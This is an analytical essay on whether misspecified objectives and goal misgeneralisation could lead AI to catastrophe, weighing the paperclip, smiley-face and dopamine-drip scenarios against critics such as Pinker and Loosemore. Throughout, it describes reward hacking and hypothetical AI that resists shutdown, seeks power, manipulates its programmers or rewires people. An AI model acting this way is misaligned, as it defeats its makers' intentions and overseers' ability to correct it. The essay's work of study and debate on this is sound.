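# Are misspecified objectives a credible source of catastrophic AI behaviour?

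## What is a misspecified objective?

In artificial intelligence, an objective is whatever a system's makers build or train it to achieve. They may write it as a rule, a numerical score, a reward or an instruction in plain English. A misspecified objective ranks some outcomes differently from how its makers would, so a system can achieve it while producing results they don't want. Since 1960, some people have argued that a capable enough machine pursuing such an objective could cause a catastrophe, meaning very many deaths or a lasting loss of human control. Critics reply that this would require engineers too careless to test what they build, and a machine intelligent enough to overpower everyone but unable to understand what people meant.

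*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical robot that cleans an office. Its owners want the office to be clean, and this is the intended objective even if nobody manages to write it down. Cleanliness is hard to measure, so the designers have the robot's camera count the patches of dirt in view. They use the count as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the intended objective. They then turn the proxy into a reward, a number that the robot's software receives after each action and that rises as the count falls.

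Reinforcement learning trains a system on such a number. The robot tries things, at first more or less at random, and an algorithm adjusts its software to make behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. The algorithm has no separate measure of whether the office is clean. Vacuuming the carpet lowers the count, but so does turning to face the wall, which is quicker. If the robot happens to try facing the wall, training will tend to strengthen the habit. In one of Amodei and colleagues' versions of this example, the robot closes its eyes instead. Researchers use the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" for earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

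Suppose the office has forty patches of dirt. A robot that vacuums most of the floor leaves three in view, and a robot that faces the wall leaves none, so facing the wall earns the highest reward even though the owners would rank it last. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward misspecification as the proxy's failure to preserve the preference ordering of the true objective. If the owners prefer outcome *a* to outcome *b*, the reward for *a* should be higher than the reward for *b*. A single reversed pair makes the objective misspecified, but doubling every reward does no harm because the order stays the same.

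Under a literal definition, an objective is misspecified if it ranks even one worse outcome above a better one. Almost every objective does this, and the misranking does no harm if the system can never bring about the worse outcome. Misspecification alone is therefore weak evidence of danger.

Designers can also misspecify an objective by leaving things out. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. A reward that covers only dirt gives the robot no reason to avoid breaking the vase. The designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot might also damage electrical sockets or walls, and nobody can list everything it should avoid in advance.

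Current language models learn from proxies too. Wang and colleagues describe a common method in which developers train a second model to predict which of two answers a human rater would prefer, then use its predictions as the reward. Some developers replace the raters with an AI judge. For mathematics and code, they can use automatic checkers, such as unit tests, which score the final answer but not how the model reached it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which the proxy diverged from its purpose. Systems trained on people's feedback grew more persuasive, so evaluators more often judged their answers correct, although the answers were correct no more often than before.

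### Three faults that look alike

Suppose the owners catch the robot facing the wall and replace the camera count with an inspector who checks every floor and never makes a mistake. The reward is now correct, but the robot may still learn the wrong goal. If the dirt in every training office lay under the desks, "remove the dirt" and "vacuum under the desks" earned the same reward, so the robot could have learned either. In an office with a muddy corridor, it may expertly vacuum the clean carpet under the desks and leave the mud. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits the training cases but differs from the intended one elsewhere, even when the reward was correct.

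In the standard laboratory example, researchers trained a video game agent (a program that acts in an environment) to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the reward had no flaw, since the agent earned it if and only if it collected the coin.

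A second experiment is more striking because the agent had evidence of its error. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing it for each wrong one. During training it often had a partner, a bot that visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it, although following was never itself rewarded. The researchers then swapped in a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent followed that one too, still steering round the obstacles, even though its inputs included the reward it had just received. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

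Goal misgeneralisation differs from plain incompetence, which Shah and colleagues call capability misgeneralisation. When they flipped the same agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, much as a cleaning robot with its lens mounted upside down would bump into desks. Their definition of goal misgeneralisation excludes such failures by setting two conditions. The system must still be able to do the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little extra tuning would get it to do so, and its behaviour must fit some other goal. The definition concerns only behaviour, so the system need not represent a goal internally or desire anything.

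The difference between incompetence and a wrong goal matters because making a system more capable usually reduces incompetence but can make a wrong goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using a model of how the world works. Improving that model should reduce the system's blunders, but if the system also has a biased idea of what to aim for, the improvement helps it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

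A system can fail in three ways: its objective can be written wrongly, it can learn a wrong goal from a correct objective (misgeneralisation), or it can pursue a correct objective badly (incompetence). Incompetence is fairly easy to tell from the other two. The first two are harder to tell apart, and researchers disagree about whether trying to separate them makes sense for systems that learn from human judgements.

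In the coin game, the distinction is clear because the reward is a piece of code, and anyone can check what reward it would give when the coin moves. Writers on AI safety often use "outer misalignment" for a gap between what the designers want and the objective they use, and "inner misalignment" for a gap between that objective and the one the system's behaviour reveals.

Suppose the cleaning robot sends its owners a photograph at the end of each shift, and their approval is the reward. During training, every photograph is accurate and the owners approve only when the office is clean. A month after delivery, the robot starts sending an old photograph of a clean room. If the objective was "a clean office, as judged by the owners", the robot misgeneralised a correct objective, but if it was "the owners approve the photograph", the objective was wrong from the start. The training record fits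 both descriptions. Choosing between them requires deciding how the owners would have responded to a faked photograph, since they never received one during training.

Shah and colleagues left open whether a failure in a real system came from a misspecified objective or from misgeneralisation. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. Perhaps its training contained few harmful questions and it had learned to be informative regardless, which would be misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they might have rewarded that very answer, which would be a misspecified objective. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy, with some raters preferring the harmful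 answer and others not.

The essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes classifying each failure by its main cause, either incorrect rewards in training or the way the system generalises from them. That helps when there is a main cause, but often both contribute, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* explicitly allows for an imperfect goal that also generalises badly. Wang and colleagues go further and list goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms and near relatives of reward hacking. That seems too loose, if only because the fixes differ. Better feedback corrects a bad reward, whereas Shah and colleagues prevented the coin failure by making the training data more varied.

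Strictly speaking, only a wrongly written objective is misspecified, and a misgeneralised goal is a different fault. The distinction matters more for repairing a system than for judging whether it could cause a catastrophe, because either fault leaves people with a competent system that works towards something they did not want. With trained language models, it is often impossible to tell which fault produced the behaviour.

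### From a wrong purpose to a catastrophe

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave an early statement of the worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener warned that people who give a machine a purpose had better be quite sure it is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

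Wiener's warning applied to machines that act so fast and irrevocably that nobody has the information to intervene before the action is complete. Speed is enough for this to happen, even if the machines are no cleverer than people, because people may not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has finished. His evidence was modest. He cited checkers programs that learned from experience and could outplay their own programmers after ten to twenty hours.

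Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in the same journal that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. This has some force against the idea that machines have a will of their own, but it doesn't address the bottle factory example, in which a machine without a will ruins the owner by carrying out the programmed intention exactly.

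The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard form of two later ideas that extended the worry from factories to highly intelligent machines. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states one of them, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a highly intelligent machine might aim only to count grains of sand or, in the best-known scenario, to make paperclips. The thesis concerns what is logically possible, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a machine whatever goal one likes is easy in practice.

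According to the instrumental convergence thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to seek certain means because they would help an agent reach its goal across a wide range of goals and situations. Continued operation is the plainest example, since a robot can't clean, count or make paperclips once someone has switched it off. Resources are another example. Bostrom credits the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro with two pioneering papers on the subject in 2008.

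None of this yet gets from a flawed reward to a disaster. For that, five things have to be true together:

1. The objective differs from the intention.
2. The system pursues the objective hard.
3. Understanding the intention does not stop it.
4. People do not notice or correct the error in time.
5. The system has enough power for the harm to be catastrophic.

The robot that faces the wall satisfies the first two links in the chain, and perhaps the third, but not the fourth, which is Wiener's condition that people cannot intervene in time. Whoever arrives at the office next morning will see the dirt, and the robot can do little to avoid being switched off. The orthogonality thesis is relevant to the third link because it allows for a machine that knows what its makers wanted but aims at something else. Instrumental convergence, if it holds for real systems, would make the fourth and fifth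 links more likely to hold, because it gives a machine with a wrong goal a reason to avoid correction and gather power. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts this with ordinary accidents such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not actively resist the cleanup.

The fifth link needs its own standard, because much harm falls short of catastrophe. Theorists usually measure a system by how far it falls below the best possible result, a scale on which a half-cleaned office and a burnt-out one are both suboptimal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses two other reference points. Baseline value is what people would have if nobody deployed the system. Orthogonal value is what they would get from a course of events unrelated to human preferences, which roughly means a world without the accumulated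 benefits of past human effort. A broken vase leaves its owners slightly below baseline value. The further an outcome falls from baseline towards orthogonal value, the more catastrophic it is. The definition does not require malice, though a capable, malicious system could push outcomes below even orthogonal value.

A threat is credible when every step leading to the harm has support. Showing that a scenario is possible is not enough. Shah and colleagues, for instance, describe a code-writing AI that has learned the goal of getting people to click "merge" on its work and ends up stealing billions of dollars to bribe them. They call the story quite implausible as written, and add that they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. Both remarks are fair, but the lack of a known obstacle is not evidence that the AI would escape notice or succeed.

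The evidence for each link also has to apply to the same system. Carlsmith's argument has six premises, and he assigns each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. By the same method, five links at 80 per cent each would give the whole chain about a one-in-three chance, and five at 50 per cent would give it about 3 per cent. The probabilities have to be conditional because the links are not independent. A machine powerful enough to do catastrophic harm may also be better at escaping correction, while one that plainly misunderstands its makers is less likely to be that powerful.

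## What happens in the classic scenarios?

In the best-known stories about AI catastrophe, pursuing a short, reasonable-sounding goal leads to disaster. The plot is much older than computers. King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), traces the plot's use in stories about machines back to *With Folded Hands*, a 1947 science fiction story.

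In the essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the AI-risk nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines a device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. Someone whose mother is inside a burning building sets the device to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. Requiring that she be alive would still permit a rescue that left her in a coma. Yudkowsky concludes that a wish is safe only if the genie granting it judges outcomes by all the same standards as the wisher.

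The cleaning robot's broken vase was a mild case of the same fault. A firefighter given the same careless instruction would carry the woman out and never consider blowing up the house, so nobody thinks to forbid it. The device has no will and no power to resist anyone. The danger comes almost entirely from how widely it searches, because it will accept any physically possible outcome that fits the description, however strange.

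### Smiles and dopamine

The first of the famous AI examples began as a serious proposal by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he suggested that engineers first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that the machines were rewarded for human happiness and punished for unhappiness.

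Yudkowsky's reply had started a debate between the two by 2006. He published a revised version in 2008, which Richard Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) reprints. In the reply, Yudkowsky considers a simpler machine that learns only from faces. Engineers train a neural network to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, then use its output as the reward for a much more powerful AI. The network has learned some boundary around the smiling examples. None of those examples was a smiley face made of a few molecules, so the training did not determine which side of the boundary such an object falls on.

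At first this makes no difference, because the AI can get smiles only from people, and making people happy is a good way to get them. Later the AI becomes more intelligent than its programmers and builds its own molecular factories. Molecular smileys use far less matter than people, so if the network counts them as smiles, the AI earns the most reward by covering the galaxy with them. Hibbard objected in 2006 that a machine able to control the galaxy could surely tell a tiny smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky later added that excluding the molecular smileys would not help much, since the AI would then produce as many smiling human faces as the available matter allowed.

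The story depends on the error staying hidden until the machine is too powerful to stop. It is quite plausible that the error would stay hidden, because the proxy and the intention agree while people are the only source of smiles, so the machine can pass its tests without deceiving anyone. The jump in power is much less well supported. Yudkowsky introduces it with the words "flash forward" and doesn't explain in the passage why nobody intervenes while the factories are being built.

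In a second group of stories, the machine's objective is happiness instead of smiles. The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in *The New Yorker* in 2012 that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on "an intravenous dopamine drip". Luke Muehlhauser, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that such a machine might rewire people's brains so that they were happiest sitting quietly in jars, because this could be easier than building and maintaining a utopia.

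Bostrom's version in *Superintelligence* begins with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres, then moves to a more efficient method. The machine copies people's minds into computers, records one minute of ecstasy and plays it on an endless loop. If the copies count as "us", this produces far more pleasure than electrodes could.

These stories are harder to dismiss than the smiley faces because the machine produces happiness itself, as instructed, rather than a crude proxy for it. But the objective leaves out everything else people care about, including whether they consented. The stories therefore depend on the claim that the machine would not stop even if it understood people's intentions, a claim Loosemore calls incoherent. Bostrom grants that the machine may know that nobody meant this, but its goal is still to make people happy. It would use its knowledge of the programmers' intentions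 only to further that goal, for instance by persuading them not to switch it off before it is strong enough to resist.

Bostrom calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation, in which a superintelligence satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. Much of the argument consists of trying to repair a goal and finding that the repair fails:

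- The goal "make us smile" leads the machine to paralyse people's faces into permanent smiles.
- If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them.
- If they give it a conscience, with the goal of avoiding guilt, it removes whatever part of itself produces guilt.

The first repair fails because it bans one method without changing the goal. The example is fair, since people do write rules like that, but such a rule is also easy to find fault with. Three or four one-line goals can't show that every goal has a perverse instantiation, especially not goals that engineers have tested and revised over several years.

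### Paperclips

A machine could also produce exactly what its makers asked for and destroy them in the process. In what Bostrom calls infrastructure profusion, an agent turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for achieving its goal, which prevents humanity from ever realising most of what it values. This can happen even when the goal itself is harmless, because the harm comes from the means.

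The paperclip maximiser is the standard example. Bostrom used it in a 2003 essay. In the *Superintelligence* version, an AI manages a factory, and its final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It can always make more with more matter and energy, so it converts the Earth and then growing parts of the universe into paperclips and the factories that make them. Nobody wanted that many paperclips, so the example is also partly a perverse instantiation.

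Bostrom argues that asking for a fixed number of paperclips doesn't solve the problem. If the goal is at least one million, the machine can keep making more, because a sensible reasoner is never completely certain of a fact about the world. There is always a tiny chance that it has miscounted, and extra paperclips make it less likely to have fallen short. If the goal is exactly one million, extra paperclips would spoil the result, but the machine can still recount them, inspect each one repeatedly, and then build vast computers to work out whether it has overlooked some way of being wrong.

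The argument compares expected utilities, where expected utility is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the machine assigns a value of 1 to a world with exactly one million paperclips and 0 to every other world. After one count it is 99.99 per cent sure of success, so stopping has an expected utility of 0.9999. A second count would make it 99.9999 per cent sure, which raises the expected utility to 0.999999. The gain is only about 0.0001, but nothing else has any value to the machine, so it recounts. The same comparison favours a third count, and eventually filling the solar system with counting equipment.

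The recounting machine is dangerous because its designers gave it only one objective, and any penalty for recounting would change what it does. If each recount lowered the machine's score by 0.001, it would stop after the first. Bostrom allows for this, saying that the failure follows unless the machine has a special kind of motivation or a penalty for wide-ranging effects on the world. The remaining problem, which is real but much smaller than the story suggests, is to write the penalty so that it tracks what people would regard as a large effect, since a bad measure would lead to bad trade-offs.

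The machine must also be unstoppable. If people could still switch it off, seizing a power station to run a better recount would be a poor plan, because it would put the paperclips at risk for a tiny gain in certainty. The fixed-number version therefore depends heavily on Bostrom's assumption that the machine has a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in power so great that nobody could stop it.

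*Superintelligence* argues that two further fixes fail. Asking for any number of paperclips between 999,000 and 1,001,000 leaves the same residual doubt. The other fix is a satisficer, a machine that stops searching once it finds a plan with, say, a 95 per cent chance of success. Bostrom replies that the first such plan it finds might be the one that maximises the probability of success, which would use the galaxy's resources. This shows that a satisficer isn't guaranteed to be safe, but Bostrom gives no reason to expect it to find that plan before "run the factory for a week".

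One participant in the *Superintelligence 12* reading group demanded that everyone drop paperclip maximisers, arguing that people settle for good enough across many goals and that a sensibly designed mind would too. Another replied that natural selection made human minds messy, but somebody writing a mind from scratch could give it a single goal. Developers have not built language models that way. Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, observed that these models learned mostly by imitating human writing and did not seem to maximise anything. They found it hard to imagine one obsessively recounting the paperclips it had fetched for a user. They also warned that newer training, which rewards models for reaching checkable answers rather than for imitation, might bring back some of this strange behaviour.

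Yudkowsky has since said that the paperclip story was originally meant to be about an AI whose makers try to give it one goal but whose training leaves it with another, which happens to be best satisfied by endless copies of some tiny shape. The shape might look a bit like a paperclip, and some writers now say "squiggle maximiser" to avoid confusion with actual paperclips. No one in this version gives a foolish order, so it is closer to goal misgeneralisation than to a misspecified objective.

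The two versions need different evidence. Better instructions might prevent the factory disaster, but they wouldn't help if training produced a goal that nobody chose. But the squiggle version needs an explanation of why training would produce a goal so unlike anything in it. The coin-seeking agent learned the wrong goal, but going to where the coin used to be is an understandable mistake, and much closer to what it was trained on than covering the galaxy in squiggles would be.

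### The Riemann hypothesis

In Bostrom's other example of infrastructure profusion, an AI has the final goal of finding out whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a particular function and, through them, how the prime numbers are distributed. To find out, the AI converts the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, including the atoms of the people who wanted the answer. LessWrong's wiki entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says the idea may have come from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The proof is harmless and is what people asked for, so all the harm comes from building the computers.

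On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof," he wrote in a letter that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Claude is Anthropic's AI model. It did not convert the solar system into computing hardware to find the proof, as the AI does in the classic scenario. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument.

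Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, finds it encouraging that Claude worked on an extremely hard problem without showing any broad desire to act in the world, and that there were no reports of it breaking into a university's computers to look for someone else's solution. Snider also says that people can leave the model unsupervised for weeks, but the work on the proof was more collaborative than that. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites an account of months of repeated, expert-guided work. Alpöge's letter describes choosing the approach and then watching Claude race ahead near the end.

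The episode counts against a crude reading of the scenario, in which the difficulty of the question is enough to drive an AI to seize the planet. The proof needed far less computing power than a solar system could supply. But the episode hardly tests Bostrom's own version, which requires a machine that values only the answer and that nobody can stop. Claude was helping a mathematician with a project, and no one has suggested that it could have taken over the solar system. A reader who replied to Snider suspected that present methods of keeping AI well behaved would fail the first time a superintelligence had a strong reason to defeat them. The reader admitted that this was an intuition with little argument behind it, but good conduct from a weaker system can't refute it.

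Checking the proof is a better comparison with the endless recount. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how, within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the result. Two of those programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. The communities then declared "full confidence" and stopped. A machine with Bostrom's goal would have carried on, because those formal proofs rest on assumptions that might conceivably be wrong. People stop because they have other things to do, while the machine in the story has nothing else to do.

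The proof is, however, a reason to worry about AI's power. Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", because methods that can produce such a proof might also make AI better at building AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, raises the opposing possibility that this kind of skill doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code. Either way, AI can now settle the Riemann hypothesis, but the single-minded goal and overwhelming power in the classic scenario are still hypothetical.

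### What the stories were for

Bostrom says that the perverse instantiations in *Superintelligence* are "only meant as illustrations". The book doesn't predict electrodes or paperclips, and it says there may be ways to avoid these failures. It claims that people find it much easier to convince themselves they have a solution than to find one. Pointing out that nobody would build an all-powerful paperclip factory is therefore not an objection to the book's claim.

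But Bostrom also writes that if we think as hard as we can about a proposed goal and find no flaw in it, we should still worry, because a superintelligence might find one. This is sound advice for engineers, but as an argument about how likely a catastrophe is, it is unfalsifiable, because finding a flaw confirms the worry and finding none is attributed to our lack of imagination.

Loosemore complains that writers repeated the scenarios so often, and with such conviction, that the scenarios acquired an "aura of respectability" despite obvious weaknesses. Loosemore thinks they rest on a small group of questionable ideas whose supporters mainly cite one another. Marcus's article, for example, brought the dopamine drip to a large general readership with little of the surrounding argument. The reading group had a similar suspicion about itself and asked its members whether fictional genies had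 influenced how they felt about perverse instantiation. One answered that a genie in a story twists the wish on purpose, to punish a rash wisher, whereas the AI only does what its goal requires. The distinction is fair, but a reader who grew up with genie stories may still find the AI scenario convincing only because it resembles them.

The complaint about persuasion is largely right, though it doesn't show that the failures are impossible. There is also a decent excuse for relying on stories, because Bostrom defines these "malignant" failures as ones that leave no chance to try again, so there could be no record of past cases. But the stories are most convincing about the flaw in the goal, which is the easiest part to establish. They also depend on a machine that no one can stop, without an argument for it. The paperclip story became famous without Bostrom's arguments for that assumption,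 which appear in other chapters of *Superintelligence*.

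## Would a clever machine misunderstand what people meant?

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the classic scenarios are self-refuting. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay in the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, he discusses the paperclips, the dopamine drip and the smiley faces, and adds a machine that floods a town because somebody told it to maintain the water level behind a dam. He objects that these scenarios assume people gifted enough to design an all-powerful machine, yet so foolish that they give it control of the universe without testing it. They also assume a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains that still wreaks havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding".

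Either half could be true without the other. Whether engineers would catch the error in testing depends on how people and companies behave. The question of whether a clever machine would make the error at all depends instead on what intelligence is, and it bears on the third link in the chain, the claim that understanding the intention does not stop the machine.

Pinker thinks good sense is part of intelligence, not a separate component that engineers might forget to install. He writes that intelligence includes choosing well between conflicting goals and "the ability to interpret the intentions of a language user in context". He is right about language. Anyone who tells a dam operator to keep the water level steady means "without drowning anybody", and a machine that missed this would not understand English very well. It would also struggle with other things it has to do in the catastrophe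 stories, such as persuading its programmers to leave it switched on.

But earlier in the same essay, while arguing that a superintelligence would have no lust for power, Pinker writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". This is very close to the orthogonality thesis, and it undermines his complaint about the machine. If goals are separate from intelligence, a machine could understand its makers' intentions perfectly and still aim at something else. Skill at weighing goals wouldn't help either if its only goal were the water level. Pinker could answer that sensible engineers would give it other goals, including doing what people mean, and they probably would. But then the town's safety depends on the goals the engineers chose, and they might have chosen badly.

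The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell avoids this difficulty. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2024 interview in which she said she didn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values. A claim about caring is the right one to make if understanding alone isn't enough, but the quoted passage gives no reason to believe it.

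### Knowing without caring

Hibbard made the same complaint about the smiley-face story thirteen years before Pinker's essay. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called the AI's power over the galaxy and its mistake about faces "contradictory assumptions".

The contradiction disappears because the network that supplies the AI's reward is separate from the part that makes its plans. The planning part can correctly distinguish molecular smileys from people, but the AI makes the smileys anyway because the reward network wrongly gives them high scores.

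Hibbard's better argument concerned the network itself. In a message of 5 June 2006, Hibbard told Yudkowsky that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build software that recognises human expressions, voices and body language more accurately than people do, so critics should not assume "such a poor implementation". Yudkowsky answered that the problem was general to supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, and that one can always appeal to some unspecified better algorithm. Two days later Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had shown no general problem, only particular examples such as primitive neural networks.

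By then Hibbard had also revised his design. In the 2004 version, one set of processes keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, and the people it currently recognises correct it by agreeing or disagreeing. Another set learns how to make them happy. This is an improvement because people could correct a network that mistook a molecule for a smile. It doesn't help much with the dopamine drip, since the drugged people would presumably agree that they were happy. Hibbard shows that a superintelligence's reward needn't contain a crude error of perception, but not that accurate perception would give the machine the right aim.

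Loosemore's attack goes deeper because it doesn't depend on how well the machine sees. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine that nobody can stop must be extremely intelligent.
2. An extremely intelligent machine knows that its own reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague, its probabilities are uncertain and it has to cut its searches short.
3. Its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan is the result of an error of this kind.
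4. The machine carries on regardless, so it must treat its own conclusions as beyond question.
5. No coherent intelligence could know that it is fallible and also act as though it were infallible.

Loosemore calls the assumption in the fourth step the "doctrine of logical infallibility". He thinks it applies to an imaginary kind of AI, the "canonical logical AI", which stores facts and goals as explicit statements and maximises a single number. If anyone did build one, he predicts, it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself as a "swarm relaxation intelligence". In such a machine, many weak constraints pull against one another until they settle, so no single badly written goal can control everything the machine does. He expects the redesign would also secure the code that compares the machine's plans with its makers' intentions. By Loosemore's count, no logical machine has human-level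 abilities, while people provide about seven billion examples of the other kind of intelligence.

He was partly right about the design of future AI. Nobody writes out a language model's knowledge as a list of statements, so in that respect these models look more like his swarm than his logical machine. But developers still train them with rewards, and a reward can be wrong whatever the design of the system that learns from it.

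The argument fails at the third step, which treats a wrong goal as an error of reasoning. Suppose the cleaning robot's owners find it facing the wall and tell it that they wanted a clean office. The robot can believe them, and it can accept that its sensors are imperfect and its arithmetic is sometimes wrong. But it was built to lower the dirt count, and it correctly predicted that facing the wall would bring the count to zero. It has made no mistake by that standard, so admitting that it is fallible gives it no reason to turn round.

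Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2011, in a passage that Loosemore quotes. He wrote that an AI's code produces whatever motives it has, but people tend to imagine a "ghost-in-the-machine", an agent that already has decent motives, receives the code as instructions and reinterprets them if the programmer has made a mistake. If the code produces a machine that pursues smiles, there is no kinder agent inside to overrule it. Defenders of the scenarios use the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care" for this point.

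One reader of Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of his paper, replied with a programming example. Suppose programmers tell a machine to maximise "benevolence", which the code defines by a formula called B001. The machine may realise that B001 isn't what people mean by the word, but it will go on maximising B001 because that is what they programmed it to do.

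Knowing what someone wants and not doing it is ordinary behaviour. Employees who "work to rule" during a dispute follow every regulation to the letter, knowing what their managers would prefer and how much trouble they are causing. Some of today's language models, when asked afterwards about a shortcut they took, answer that it was not what the user wanted.

Loosemore dismissed the B001 reply as repeating the standard line. He thought designers who set out to give an AI empathy would succeed, "assuming the designers knew what empathy was, and knew how to design it". That is a large assumption, and almost all of the disagreement between the two sides is about it.

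The obvious remedy is to give the machine the goal of doing what its makers mean, which a superintelligence would understand. The usual reply is that programmers have to put this goal into an early version of the machine, which isn't yet clever enough to understand it, and later versions then pursue whatever the early one was aiming at. This reply was stronger in 2013 than it is now, since language models understand ordinary instructions long before they are too powerful to stop. But the programmers still have to make the machine act on what it understands.

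Loosemore's argument about safeguards is stronger. He proposes "checking code" that compares the machine's plans with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called a similar proposal "an extremely good idea", but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might find it easier to rewire their brains than to improve the code. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to consult its programmers would rewire their brains before asking whether they minded. He says this would happen only if its designers had ranked efficiency above everything else, and that they could easily rank it lower.

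Loosemore is right on this point. A machine that follows the rule "ask before you act" can't rewire people before it asks them. The designers would still have to specify which actions need permission and what counts as permission, since a machine could satisfy a careless version of the rule by wording its questions so that people always said yes. But that is a recognisable engineering problem, and people could look for the fault while the machine was still weak.

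Loosemore also argues that a machine that ignores overwhelming evidence about the dopamine drip probably "spent its entire childhood pulling the same kind of stunt", and so would never have become superintelligent.

This is a strong argument against scenarios in which a machine misunderstands people. A system that can't work out what "make us happy" means would also fail to predict that its programmers were about to shut it down, so it would be bad at plotting against them. Pinker, Hibbard and Loosemore are therefore right that the stories can't rely on a literal-minded machine that misunderstands people and still takes over the world.

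The argument is much weaker against a machine that understands what people mean but doesn't care. Such a machine can have an excellent model of human beings, because a good model helps it achieve its goals. The fault is only in those goals, so there is no reason to expect similar faults in its engineering or strategy. The only part of the argument that still applies is that a machine that routinely ignored what people meant would also do so in small matters, and its makers would probably notice unless it had some reason to behave well while it was weak. But the chance that people would notice the fault is no reason to think that intelligence would cure it.

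### Would it question its own goal?

Besides understanding its makers, a cleverer machine might ask whether its goal was worth pursuing, and give it up. Müller and Cannon (2021) build an argument on this possibility in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reduce the case for an existential risk from AI to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that the orthogonality thesis is true. They accept both premises but say that "intelligence" means something different in each.

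They argue that "intelligence" in the premise about superintelligence means general intelligence, the broad range of abilities that people have, while in the orthogonality thesis it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. An argument that switches meanings doesn't establish its conclusion, so they try using a single meaning throughout.

- If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so a machine that outdoes people at nearly everything should be able to do so too.
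- If both are about instrumental intelligence, it becomes unclear why the machine would be dangerous. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any human, but they know nothing of the world outside the board.

To become dangerous, a Go program would have to look beyond the game and see that people could switch it off. Müller and Cannon compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They imagine a superintelligent Go program that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but apparently can't think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They ask what would prevent a program capable of the first thought from having the second, and say the line between them "seems to be arbitrary".

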